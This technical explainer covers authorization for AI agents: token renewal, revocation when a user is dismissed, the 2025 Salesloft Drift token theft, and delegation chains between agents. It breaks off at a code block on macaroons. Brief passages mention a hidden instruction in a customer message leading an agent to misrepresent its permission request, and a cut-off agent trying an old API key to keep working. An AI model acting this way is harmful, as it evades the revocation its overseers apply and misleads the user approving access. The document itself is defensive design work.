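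In a later experiment, Martin and colleagues had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a gateway outside the sandboxes passed the agents' requests to the shared database and code repository. A company could use a similar gateway to renew access tokens and attach them to outgoing requests, so the agents would never hold the tokens.

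### How the application renews its access

When the access token for the chat service expires, the application needs a new one. If the last ID-JAG has expired too, Parecki and colleagues describe the following order:

1. If Alice's ID token is still valid, the application exchanges it for a new ID-JAG.
2. If the ID token has expired, the application uses a refresh token from Acme's identity provider to get a new ID token, and exchanges that. Some identity providers also accept the refresh token directly in exchange for an ID-JAG, which saves a request.
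3. If the application has no working refresh token, it sends Alice back to the identity provider to log in.

In this design, the chat service shouldn't issue its own refresh token, because the application could then keep renewing its access there without going back to Acme. Acme's identity provider can apply its current policy each time the application requests a new ID-JAG.

The draft's examples use these lifetimes:

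| Credential | Lifetime in the examples |
| --- | --- |
| ID-JAG | 60 to 1,000 seconds by its timestamps, 300 by its stated expiry |
| ID token | 3,600 seconds (one hour) |
| Access token | 86,400 seconds (one day) |
| Refresh token | 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) |

These lifetimes are illustrations, not requirements, and they aren't entirely consistent. In the AI agent example, the timestamps inside the ID-JAG set its lifetime at 60 seconds, while the identity provider's reply lists 300. An application that relied on the reply could keep presenting the grant for four minutes after it expired.

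The application in that example also never asks for a refresh token. It can obtain its last ID-JAG just before the ID token expires, an hour after login, and then use the resulting access token for a day. The agent can work for about 25 hours, but it can't connect to new tools after the first hour. The clean-up agent would stop on its second day, but it could finish with the 14-day refresh token from the draft's SAML example.

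The long-lived secret has therefore moved to the refresh token. Something similar happens in SAML, where a five-minute assertion leads to a cookie that lasts all day. This is still better than a separate long-lived credential at each of ten tools, because Acme can cancel one refresh token centrally, and the identity provider must check that the application presenting it is the one that received it. But that token may give access to every tool that Acme has approved for the application.

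A refresh token may also expire during a longer task. When the application exchanges it directly for an ID-JAG, the identity provider shouldn't return a new refresh token. An ordinary refresh, which returns an ID token, can include a replacement if the identity provider allows it. Acme has to decide how long Alice's original login should count. If it permits unlimited replacements, an agent could still be relying on a January login in December.

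### The cost of short lifetimes

Shorter access tokens give a thief less time and bring policy changes into effect sooner, but the application has to renew them more often:

```
renewals per day = agents × tools × 86,400 / token lifetime in seconds
```

With 1,000 agents that each use 10 tools around the clock, the numbers are:

| Access token lifetime | Renewals per day | Average per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
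| 5 minutes | 2,880,000 | 33 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 0.1 |

These are upper bounds, because an application can wait to renew a token until the agent next needs that tool. Thirty-three renewals a second is a modest load for a large identity provider, even though each one involves a policy decision and several signatures. The load on a popular tool could be more of a problem, because Acme's agents would send the chat service only 3.3 renewals a second, but a thousand customers like Acme would send more than 3,000.

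Requests can also arrive in bursts well above these averages. If all 1,000 agents start at 02:00 and connect to everything at once, they need 10,000 tokens in the first few seconds, and these all expire together five minutes later. Applications can spread the load by renewing each token at a random moment shortly before it expires.

Otsuka and colleagues worry more generally about the overhead of verifying agents. They note that nobody has established baseline measurements for large agent fleets, and that if every agent talks to every other, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents. Renewing tokens takes much less work, because it grows only in proportion to the number of agents and tools and happens once per token instead of once per call. One-hour tokens seem a reasonable default for the clean-up agent, with five-minute tokens for tools where an hour of misuse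 would be serious.

### Asking for approval when the user is away

Renewal can keep an agent running, but the identity provider may still require a fresher or stronger login from Alice, a procedure called step-up authentication. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, the login must be no more than five seconds old. This is a minor interruption if Alice is at her desk, but the night agent would have to wait until morning.

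Step-up authorization is a different procedure that lets a client ask for more permissions during a task. Agents often need this because they may not know at the start which permissions a task requires. A client that requested only the new permission might get a token without the old ones, so the clean-up agent could gain the right to merge records but lose the right to read them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that clients using the July version of MCP should keep the permissions they requested earlier. It also documents how to request refresh tokens for long-running work.

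CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets Alice approve a request without returning to the application:

1. The application sends a request about Alice directly to Acme's identity provider.
2. The identity provider sends a prompt to her phone, which she registered in advance.
3. Alice approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the identity provider issues tokens to the application.

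These include an ID token, so the application should be able to exchange it for an ID-JAG in the usual way.

Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. If each of 1,000 agents asked for one approval an hour, Acme's 200 employees would receive 24,000 prompts a day, or one per person every 12 minutes around the clock. Nobody would read them carefully, so the objection is right about routine actions. But CIBA works well for rare, serious ones, such as offering a customer a 40% discount. Since Alice may not answer for hours, the agent also needs a way to save its work and do something else while it waits.

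IETF's *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, a set of slides about a proposed OAuth extension, describes a similar procedure in which a long-running agent picks the permission it needs and then asks a human to approve it. Services would have to describe their permissions in ordinary language so that a language model could choose between them. It would be safer to show Alice the service's own description than one written by the agent, because a hidden instruction in a customer's message could lead the agent to misrepresent its request.

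### Agents that start without a user

Some agents already start work without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the coding agent Devin can watch a Slack channel and start on a problem without being tagged. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes Devin, expects agents to start 90% of their sessions themselves within a year or two. He is predicting demand for his own product, but a smaller share would still mean many agents running without a user present.

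Acme could run its night agent on Alice's refresh token, but an agent that serves the whole sales team would then depend on one person's logins. If Alice took three weeks off and the identity provider didn't replace her 14-day refresh token, the summaries would stop before she got back.

The alternative is to give the agent its own authority. In another IETF (2026) draft, an agent is a workload with its own identifier and credentials, and may act on behalf of a user or a system. This describes the night agent more accurately, since Alice isn't directing it. An ID-JAG doesn't suit such an agent, because the ID-JAG's subject has to be a user and the application has to start from that user's login. OAuth's client credentials grant lets a client get a token in its own name, but the service has to support the grant and decide what the client may do.

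Independent authority can easily become too broad. One aim of the AAuth proposal is to stop companies from giving highly privileged service accounts to agents that act for a user. Acme should therefore give the night agent permission only to read the customer channels and post in one sales channel.

Companies can make a different choice for each tool. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs one query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The agent can't send email itself, so the surrounding software sends the message after someone approves it.

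### How far renewal answers the objection

Otsuka and colleagues see SAML's reliance on a session and a browser as one example of a wider problem with what older standards assume about people. OAuth expects a person to consent during the request, and it expects a single handover of authority. Agents act long after anyone has consented and call many services in one task. Companies that apply OAuth unchanged therefore either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad static key. Otsuka and colleagues also warn that a token can remain valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed.

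Renewal solves the session problem fairly well. The clean-up agent can use a series of short-lived credentials, so it doesn't need a browser or an eleven-day session. An ID-JAG also avoids the choice between the user's own token and a static key, since it names the client and works at only one authorization server. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that companies have used offline access and delegated processing for background work for years.

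The consent problem is only partly solved. Acme's administrators approve the application in advance, and CIBA can reach Alice later, but everything still depends on a user logging in. Renewal doesn't help with authority that passes through several agents. The OAuth working group is reconsidering some of these assumptions. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of meetings in September and October on whether they still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

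Renewal also doesn't show whether anyone still wants the work done. Suppose that on the third day Acme decides to replace its customer-records service, and nobody remembers to stop the clean-up agent. Every renewal still succeeds, because Alice still works there and the application is still approved. McGuinness, who co-wrote the ID-JAG draft, distinguishes between a session, which determines where an agent can continue, and a "mission", which explains why it may. His *Mission-Bound OAuth* proposes that the authorization server keep a lasting record of each mission, including its purpose and limits, so that someone can end the mission independently of any token.

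This would address the clean-up agent's problem if somebody remembers to end the mission. But it would add lookups and checks to a system that many other applications already depend on. McGuinness acknowledges that an authorization server needs to be much more resilient than an ordinary token service if it decides whether agents may keep working, and he leaves this problem for later. A simpler precaution is to set an end date for each long task and refuse renewals after it, so that somebody has to decide whether the work should continue.

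## Shutting an agent off across many services

Single sign-on lets Acme disable an employee's account in one place, which administrators call central deprovisioning. But disabling Alice's account at the identity provider is only the first of four steps needed to remove her access completely.

| Act | Usual mechanism | What can survive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse new assertions | Disable the user at the identity provider | Open sessions and existing tokens |
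| Remove her account at each service | SCIM | Tokens that an API accepts without looking up the account |
| End her open sessions | SAML single logout | API tokens |
| Cancel tokens already issued | Revocation by the authorization server that issued them | Data the agent has already copied |

When Acme disables Alice's account, the identity provider stops signing statements about her. The chat service still lets her in, because her existing cookies and access tokens pass its checks.

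SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is an IETF standard from 2015 for copying user records into services and keeping them up to date. When Alice leaves, Acme's system sends the chat service a request to delete her record or mark it inactive, roughly like this:

```
PATCH /Users/alice-record
{ "op": "replace", "path": "active", "value": false }
```

The service has to offer a SCIM interface, and its developers have to decide what happens when an account is marked "inactive." A well-designed service also ends Alice's sessions and cancels her tokens, but some only block her next login, which the identity provider already does.

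Single logout ends browser sessions, not access tokens, and support for it is optional. The identity provider keeps a list of the services that Alice reached during her current login, and sends each one a logout request with her NameID and a session number. These requests often travel through her browser so that each service can delete its cookie. This works well when Alice clicks "Log out", but badly when an administrator disables her account, because her browser isn't there to carry the messages. SAML also allows direct requests between servers, but then the service must be able to cancel a session without the browser's help.

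Only the authorization server that issued a token can cancel it. OAuth has had a standard revocation request since 2013, but the client that holds the token has to send it. The agent's vendor could revoke Alice's tokens this way, but Acme can't because it never sees them.

### How long access can survive

Suppose Acme disables Alice and nobody tells the chat service. In the worst case, the identity provider signed an ID-JAG for her agent a moment earlier. The application can hold that grant until just before it expires, then exchange it for an access token that lasts its full lifetime:

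```
longest surviving access = grant lifetime + access-token lifetime
```

With lifetimes from the examples by Parecki and colleagues, and with shorter access tokens for comparison, the results are:

| ID-JAG lifetime | Access-token lifetime | Longest surviving access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 seconds | 86,400 seconds | 24 hours 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 86,400 seconds | 24 hours 5 minutes |
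| 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 10 minutes |

Submitting the same ID-JAG several times doesn't extend the limit, because the last valid submission still comes before the grant expires. Almost all of the exposure in the first two rows comes from the access token, whose lifetime the chat service sets, so shortening the identity provider's grants from 1,000 seconds to 300 reduces it very little.

The formula holds only if the identity provider issues no more grants once it has disabled Alice. For refresh tokens, Parecki and colleagues require the provider to check for revocation. For ID tokens, they require it to validate the token and apply Acme's policy, but do not list the status of the user's account as a separate check. An identity provider that checked only the signature, audience and expiry could keep issuing ID-JAGs until Alice's one-hour ID token expired, which would raise the 24 hours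 5 minutes to 25 hours 5 minutes. Acme can test for this by disabling a dummy user and trying the exchange.

A refresh token from the chat service removes the limit. The draft advises services against issuing one in exchange for an ID-JAG but doesn't forbid it. Refresh tokens from old consent screens are a more likely problem. If Alice clicked "Allow" last year, before Acme adopted ID-JAGs, that grant may still work.

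### Alice's dismissal at 10:00

Suppose Acme dismisses Alice on a Monday and disables her account at exactly 10:00. She logged in to the chat service at 08:30, and it keeps sessions open for 12 hours. Her agent received a five-minute ID-JAG just before 10:00 and hasn't used it yet. If Acme does nothing else, her access ends as follows:

| Access | When it ends |
| --- | --- |
| New logins through Acme | Monday 10:00 |
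| New ID-JAGs, if the identity provider checks her account | Monday 10:00 |
| The unused ID-JAG | Monday 10:05 |
| Her browser session at the chat service | Monday 20:30 |
| A day-long access token obtained with that ID-JAG | Tuesday 10:05 |
| A refresh token from an old consent screen | When the chat service cancels or expires it |
| An API key she pasted into a configuration file | When somebody finds and cancels it |

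Collecting her laptop at 10:00 doesn't stop the agent, because it runs on the vendor's servers. If her session in the vendor's application is still open, she can also keep giving the agent instructions from home. Even then, with five-minute access tokens, the agent would lose access to the chat service by 10:10 at the latest.

### Faster routes

Stopping the agent sooner requires news of the dismissal to pass from Acme to the chat service's authorization server, and from there to the service's API. Different standards cover these two steps, and a service that implements only one may still be slow to stop the agent.

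With token introspection, an API that receives a call sends the token to its authorization server, which reports whether the token is active. Cancellation then takes effect on the next call. This adds a request to every call, so APIs often cache the result. If they cache it for 60 seconds, a cancelled token can keep working for up to 60 seconds.

A status list lets an API check whether tokens have been cancelled without asking the authorization server about each one. The server assigns every token a position in a long list, where a single bit can show whether the token is still valid, and publishes the list as a signed, compressed file. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. An API that downloads the list every five minutes may accept a cancelled token for up to five minutes, so the list is useful for tokens that last a day but has almost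 no benefit if they expire within five minutes anyway.

Neither method notifies the chat service that Alice has been dismissed. If its authorization server still lists her as a valid user, introspection will keep reporting her tokens as active. SCIM can send this notification, but *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) recommends the Shared Signals Framework for urgent changes, because SCIM updates depend on periodic polling, which is too slow.

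Shared Signals is an OpenID Foundation standard for sending signed security events between companies. CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation Profile) defines some of the events, such as "session revoked" and "credential changed". At 10:00, Acme's identity provider could send the chat service an event reporting that Alice's session is revoked. The chat service checks the signature, finds her account and decides what to do, so Acme needs to know in advance whether the service will cancel API tokens or only close browser sessions.

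*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a more direct method, in which an identity provider or security tool tells an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. This matches what Acme wants at 10:00 better than anything else here. But the draft, last revised on 24 February, has expired without a working group adopting it (IETF, *Global Token Revocation*, 2026).

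| Mechanism | Step it covers | What the service must implement | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token introspection | Authorization server to API | A status endpoint, and an API that calls it | IETF standard since 2015 |
| Status lists | Authorization server to API | A published list, and an API that downloads it | Specification from the IETF's OAuth working group |
| SCIM | Acme to the service | An interface for user records, and a rule that cancels tokens | IETF standard since 2015 |
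| Shared Signals and CAEP | Acme to the service | An event receiver, account matching and a response to each event | Final OpenID specifications since 2025 |
| Global Token Revocation | Acme to the authorization server | An endpoint that cancels all of a user's tokens | Expired individual draft |

If Acme uses ten tools, it depends on ten companies to build these things. Short-lived access tokens expire without a message from Acme, so they are the better first step for most tools. Signals matter most where even ten minutes of access would be serious, or where the company behind a tool won't shorten its token lifetimes.

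### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which sells customer-records software, and to other services such as Google Workspace.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, where it keeps its code, from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from Salesforce accounts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The report found no vulnerability in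 Salesforce itself. The attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. The public notice that day asked customers to reconnect, but Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that it didn't mention the theft of tokens. The notice also wrongly told customers without a Salesforce connection that the issue didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had used tokens from Drift's email integration on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens in response, more than a week after the Salesforce tokens were revoked.

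Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, also reports hundreds of affected organisations. Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* puts the number above 700, but it is a secondary account. Several victims were security companies, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

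Cloudflare's timeline is the most detailed. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, spent several days exploring, and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare didn't learn of this until 23 August, three days after the revocation. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare then found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

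If Drift had used ID-JAGs, Salesforce would not normally have issued it refresh tokens, and a copied access token would have expired within a day. The attacker was active in Cloudflare's account for about four and a half days, so one token would not have lasted the whole time. But the attacker could have completed the export with a single five-minute token.

The attacker might also have been able to get new ID-JAGs. He had access to the environment where Drift kept its credentials, and Clari/Salesloft's published summary of the investigation lists secrets from environment variables among the things he took. If Drift had stored its private key and its customers' identity-provider refresh tokens there, he could have requested ID-JAGs as if he were the real application. Those refresh tokens can cover several tools, so the damage could even have been greater. Short lifetimes would have helped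 much more if Drift had kept its private key in a separate signing service, because the attacker would then have needed continuing access to that service to get new ID-JAGs.

Central issuance would have given each customer its own log of Drift's requests and one place to refuse them, but someone would still have had to notice the theft. Most of the harm came from the twelve-day delay between the first known theft and the revocation, because once Salesloft and Salesforce acted, they could cancel every customer's Salesforce connection at once. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to find and revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time.

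It's also unclear whether ID-JAGs would have suited Drift. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let any visitor to its website contact the company. Those visitors don't log in through Cloudflare's identity provider, and no employee has to be present, so Drift resembles Acme's night agent more than the agent that answers Alice's questions.

The attacker also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop about a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved range. The post also recommends DPoP, shared signals and standard token revocation, all of which fit Okta's products, but the attack tested only the address restriction. Many companies don't set such restrictions because the work is manual and needs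 information from every vendor.

The same kind of theft happened again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, starting in late October 2025, attackers stole and reused valid tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce.

### Agents whose owner has left

An agent that uses Alice's identity loses its access when hers runs out. But if Alice set up the night agent and Acme gave it a separate account, disabling Alice's won't affect it, and it will keep posting summaries with nobody responsible for it.

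SCIM could help here if services kept records of agents as well as users. Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, propose a standard record with a name, a unique identifier, an "active" flag and a list of owners. Kushwaha's draft adds a lifecycle state and dates of validity. Without the formal schema names, the night agent's record might look like this:

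```
{
  "displayName": "Night complaints agent",
  "agentUserName": "night-complaints",
  "active": true,
  "owners": [ { "value": "alice-record" } ],
  "lifecycleState": { "state": "active" },
  "validTo": "2027-03-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

When Alice leaves, Acme could search each service for active agents that list her as an owner, then reassign them or shut them down. But the owners field is optional, and the sample agent in the draft by Wahl and colleagues has no owner. The draft also doesn't specify what should happen to an agent that loses its last owner. Acme should set its own rule, such as suspending the agent after a week unless somebody takes it over. An owner can be a group, which is safer than one person as long as the group isn't empty.

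The "active" flag has the same weakness for agents as for users, since each service decides what it means. Kushwaha is stricter about what must happen to existing access:

| State | Use | Existing tokens and sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspended | A temporary, reversible stop | The service should revoke or suspend them |
| Quarantined | A security investigation | The service must revoke them, block all access and preserve the record unchanged |
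| Archived | Permanent removal | The service must revoke them and should keep the record for audit |

He separates quarantine from suspension because a compromised agent can do a lot between the first warning and an administrator's response. An archived agent can never return under the same identity, so if Acme needs its function again, it has to create a new agent. This keeps the old record of actions intact. A service should also treat an agent as suspended once its "validTo" date has passed, so the night agent above would stop at the end of March 2027 even if no one remembered to suspend it.

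Both proposals are individual drafts, and the one with the basic record was due to expire on 7 December 2026. An earlier draft, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), expired in April. Acme can't expect its tools to support any of these drafts yet, so for now it needs its own inventory of agents and owners.

### Work that stops halfway

Cutting off an agent can also leave its work half-finished. Suppose the clean-up agent is merging two entries for Hartley in the customer-records service. It copies the contacts to one entry, moves the invoices, and then deletes the other entry. If its token stops working after it moves the invoices, Hartley still has two entries, one without invoices. A salesperson who opens that one may conclude that Hartley has never bought anything.

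The service can prevent this by offering the merge as a single operation that either completes or changes nothing. If it can't, the application should record each finished step outside the agent, so that a colleague's agent can resume or undo the work. None of the states in Kushwaha's draft allows an agent to finish its current step and then stop.

Acme can get a similar effect from expiry. For a planned departure, it can tell the vendor to start no new work, then refuse further ID-JAGs and let the existing tokens run out. With five-minute lifetimes, the agent has up to ten minutes to finish. After a theft or a hostile dismissal, Acme should cancel the tokens at once and repair the records later.

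In both cases the vendor should also stop the agent's process. An agent that starts getting errors from the customer-records service may try another route, such as an old API key. It may also still have customer data in memory, which revoking its access doesn't delete.

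## When agents pass work to other agents

Suppose Alice has to renew a contract with Hartley and asks her agent for a briefing. The agent passes the background work to a research agent from a second vendor. The research agent needs the current contract, which Acme keeps in a document store that another company runs. Alice has permission to read the contract, but she may never have heard of the research agent.

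At each call, somebody has to establish whose rights the caller is using and who the caller is:

| Call | Whose rights | Who is acting | Who can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's agent calls the research agent | Alice's | Alice's agent | The research vendor, using a token from its own authorization server |
| The research agent calls the document store | Alice's | The research agent | The document store, if the token identifies both parties |
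| The document store's API calls its internal file storage | Alice's | The API | The document company only |

Otsuka and colleagues consider OAuth inadequate for delegation chains like this. The call to the document store is the hardest to check because the store has no contact with Alice or her agent at that moment and has to rely on what the research agent's token contains.

### Impersonation and delegation

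The easiest approach is for Alice's agent to get an access token for the document store and hand it to the research agent. OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Condition for Delegation Restriction Version 1.0* (2009) calls the equivalent practice with SAML assertions "forwarding". An intermediary reuses the credential unchanged, so the final service can't detect the intermediary. The document store would log the research agent's request as coming from Alice's agent, and the research agent could do everything else the token permits. DPoP blocks forwarding because the research agent doesn't have the matching key, unless a developer carelessly shares that too.

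Forwarding is a form of impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines impersonation as an arrangement in which one party has another's rights in some context and can't be distinguished from it there. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity and clearly represents someone else. If the research agent impersonates Alice, the document store's log shows that Alice opened the contract at 14:03. With delegation, the log can show that the research agent opened it for her. An authorization server can limit the scope and duration of both, so impersonation doesn't necessarily give an agent more access, but it hides who used that access.

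In a token exchange, the client sends a subject token for the person whose rights it wants to use. In Jones's examples, a request with only a subject token results in impersonation. For delegation, the client adds an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. The authorization server still decides whether to identify both parties in the token it issues.

A subject token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. If Alice's token named the research agent in this claim, the server could refuse a request from any other agent. Jones allows servers to accept exchange requests from clients that don't authenticate, but warns that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others.

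### A token with three parties

With delegation, the research agent's access token for the document store might decode to this, with addresses shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.documents.example",
  "aud": "api.documents.example",
  "sub": "U20417",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "iat": 1796000000,
  "exp": 1796000300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sales-agent"
    }
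  }
}
```

The subject is Alice. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the research agent, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor, Alice's agent. If the research agent passed the work to a fourth party, the authorization server would identify that party in a new outer "act" claim and nest the existing two inside it.

An "act" claim can contain only information about the actor's identity. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning there, so the token doesn't record when Alice's agent passed on the work or how long that agent's access lasted.

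Jones requires the document store to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The store can check whether Alice may read the contract and whether the research agent may act for her. It can't use the involvement of Alice's agent, an earlier actor, as a reason to refuse the request, even if Acme learned an hour ago that an attacker had taken over that agent.

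This rule is defensible because the document store can't verify the earlier actors and would otherwise need a policy on every agent that might appear in a chain. But the instructions came from Alice's agent, so the rule excludes information that matters when that agent is compromised.

### SAML's stricter rule

OASIS had taken nearly the opposite position in 2009. Its delegation condition adds a list of delegates to an assertion, ordered from least to most recent. Each entry identifies one delegate and can also record roughly when the delegation happened and how the delegate authenticated to the identity provider, if it used a SAML assertion.

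A relying service must evaluate the whole list, and OASIS says it should accept the assertion only if it would let every delegate act for the subject. Under this rule, the document store should refuse the request if it doesn't trust Alice's agent, even though the research agent is making the request.

The list of intermediaries is a condition because a SAML service must reject an assertion if it can't evaluate one of the conditions. In February 2009, a developer wrote to OASIS's committee that the existing way to list intermediaries was only advisory. His group was adding delegation to Shibboleth, a widely used SAML software package, and didn't want existing websites to "blindly accept" assertions that came from delegation instead of a direct login. The published specification acknowledges that this will disrupt existing services until their owners decide to allow indirect access.

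JWTs have the opposite default. Software normally ignores JWT claims it doesn't recognise, so an older document store would read the three-party token as an ordinary token for Alice. It would therefore treat a token that the authorization server issued for delegation as an impersonation token.

Shibboleth did implement the condition. According to Shibboleth's *Delegation Rule*, a site can permit delegation in general or require specific delegates. Requiring specific delegates works well for a company with one portal that calls a few known services. It would be harder to maintain for agents that choose their own helpers, because Acme and the document store can't list in advance every agent that might take part.

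### Where the ID-JAG stops

Alice's agent can use an ID-JAG to reach the research agent if the research vendor accepts logins from Acme's identity provider. The research agent can't use the same ID-JAG at the document store. Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing an ID-JAG at another service, but say that the identity provider that service trusts may issue a new one.

To request a new ID-JAG, the research agent would need a login assertion or refresh token for Alice that the identity provider had issued to the research vendor. It has neither, because Alice logged in to her own agent's application. If that application sent its ID token to the research vendor, Acme's identity provider would have to reject it, because the token's audience is a different client.

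The draft's gap in handling actor tokens already affects two agents at one vendor, and it matters here too. Version 04 also leaves open whether the ID-JAG should include an "act" claim when a client sends an actor token.

Parecki and colleagues warn that a valid subject token could be paired with an unrelated actor token. This mismatch is more dangerous when a vendor serves many companies. Suppose the research vendor has a valid subject token for Alice and also runs an agent for Globex. Through a bug, it sends Alice's token with the actor token of Globex's agent. If the identity provider didn't detect the mismatch, Globex's agent could read Acme's contract with Hartley. A "may_act" claim or a record of which agent Acme approved would let the identity provider detect it.

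For now, Acme can avoid most of these problems by having Alice's agent fetch the contract itself. The agent gets its own ID-JAG for the document store and sends the relevant passages to the research agent, which then needs no access to the store. The research vendor still receives confidential text, and its agent has to ask Alice's agent for any other document it needs. This is a reasonable compromise for a single contract, but it would be slow for searching thousands of files.

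### Continuing the chain through the identity provider

McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes a way for the research agent to get its own ID-JAG without a new login. In the example, it would work like this:

1. When Acme's identity provider issues the first ID-JAG, it creates a random chain ID. It records the user, the details of her login, the services and scopes that later requests may include, the maximum number of actors and an expiry time.
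2. Alice's agent passes the chain ID to the research vendor over a protected channel.
3. A party that the identity provider trusts for this purpose, such as the research vendor's authorization server, signs an assertion that the research agent is now acting in the chain. The assertion lasts at most 300 seconds and works only with the research agent's key.
4. The research agent sends the assertion to Acme's identity provider, along with its own credential and a request for access to the document store.
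5. The identity provider checks the request against the limits from step 1 and issues an ID-JAG for the document store.

The research agent can't skip the identity provider, because each service may use a different identifier for Alice and only the identity provider can convert between them. Going through the identity provider also gives Acme a log of every step between companies and a chance to refuse each one.

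The chain ID never appears in an ID-JAG or an access token, so the document store and the chat service can't use it to link their records about Alice. A thief who obtained only the chain ID couldn't get a token with it, because it isn't a credential.

The limits are harder to set than to enforce. A later request can't include a service or scope that the identity provider didn't authorize at the start, but Alice's agent may not know then that the research will involve the document store. McGuinness lets each company decide how to choose the list. If Acme authorizes all ten tools for every chain, the limit will rarely stop anything, but agents will often have to stop and ask for more if it authorizes only the obvious ones. The proposal is an individual draft from June 2026, so companies can't expect products to support it.

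### Proving who took part

The document store can verify that its own authorization server signed the three-party token, but the signature doesn't prove that "sales-agent" ever took part. If the authorization server added the wrong agent by mistake, the API couldn't detect the error.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) makes these lists more precise but doesn't solve this problem. It requires every actor to have an "iss" value as well as a "sub" value, because many companies may have an agent called "research-agent". An authorization server that adds an actor must keep all earlier actors unchanged. It must also set a maximum length for the chain and refuse any request that would exceed it, rather than drop an earlier actor.

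McGuinness recommends that systems connecting several companies support at least four actors. The three-party token has two, since Alice is the subject rather than an actor. The profile doesn't require servers to detect loops, but the maximum number of actors also protects against them. If two agents kept passing the same task back and forth, the list of actors would grow each time until the server refused.

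The profile also ties a token to the current actor's key when the companies use DPoP or a similar method. McGuinness points out in a blog post about the proposal that without this, another party can present a stolen token without the service detecting it. But the key identifies only the current actor. The profile treats everything earlier in the chain as an assertion by whoever issued the latest token.

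*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), an IETF draft, has each authorization server sign a receipt when it adds an actor, and links the receipts together. Without these receipts, according to the draft's introduction, a recipient can't verify earlier steps independently of the current issuer. With them, the document store could confirm that the research vendor's authorization server had added Alice's agent, without relying on its own server to report this correctly.

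A receipt shows what an authorization server recorded, but that record could be wrong. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each agent sign a statement confirming that it took part and naming where it authorized the next request to go. A dishonest server couldn't forge this statement without the agent's key. But the statement wouldn't show that Alice wanted the contract, or that her agent gave the research agent sensible instructions.

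More evidence usually means more disclosure. The actor profile reveals to the document store that Acme uses both AI vendors, which Acme might prefer to keep private. A competing IETF draft from June 2026 lets companies choose between six profiles. Three rely on the issuer's declarations, and the other three add signatures from the actors. In each group, one profile discloses the full chain, one discloses a subset of it, and one discloses only the current actor.

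South and colleagues' 2025 framework focuses on proving that a person authorized the agent. It adds two tokens to Alice's ordinary ID token: an agent-ID token that describes the agent, and a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what Alice allows. The delegation token is stronger evidence of Alice's intention than an ID-JAG, which records Acme's policy. The framework fits the first handover best. For the research agent, somebody would have to issue another delegation token that stayed within Alice's limits, and the document store would have to check both delegation tokens.

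Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group is developing, cover calls inside a company. When the document store's API receives the research agent's request, it exchanges the access token for a short-lived internal token that identifies Alice and describes the request. Each internal service can then verify which user the request is for, and an intruder in one of those services can't simply invent a request on behalf of another user. The internal token has no use outside the document company, so it doesn't help the research agent gain access to the document store.

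### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Alice's agent can't narrow an ordinary signed token by editing its text, because any change invalidates the signature. The agent would have to ask an authorization server for a narrower token. Macaroons, which researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting a server. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code.

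Suppose it is 14:00, and Alice's agent has a macaroon that allows it to read every document in the sales folder until 18:00. The research agent needs one contract for ten minutes. The codes are:

```
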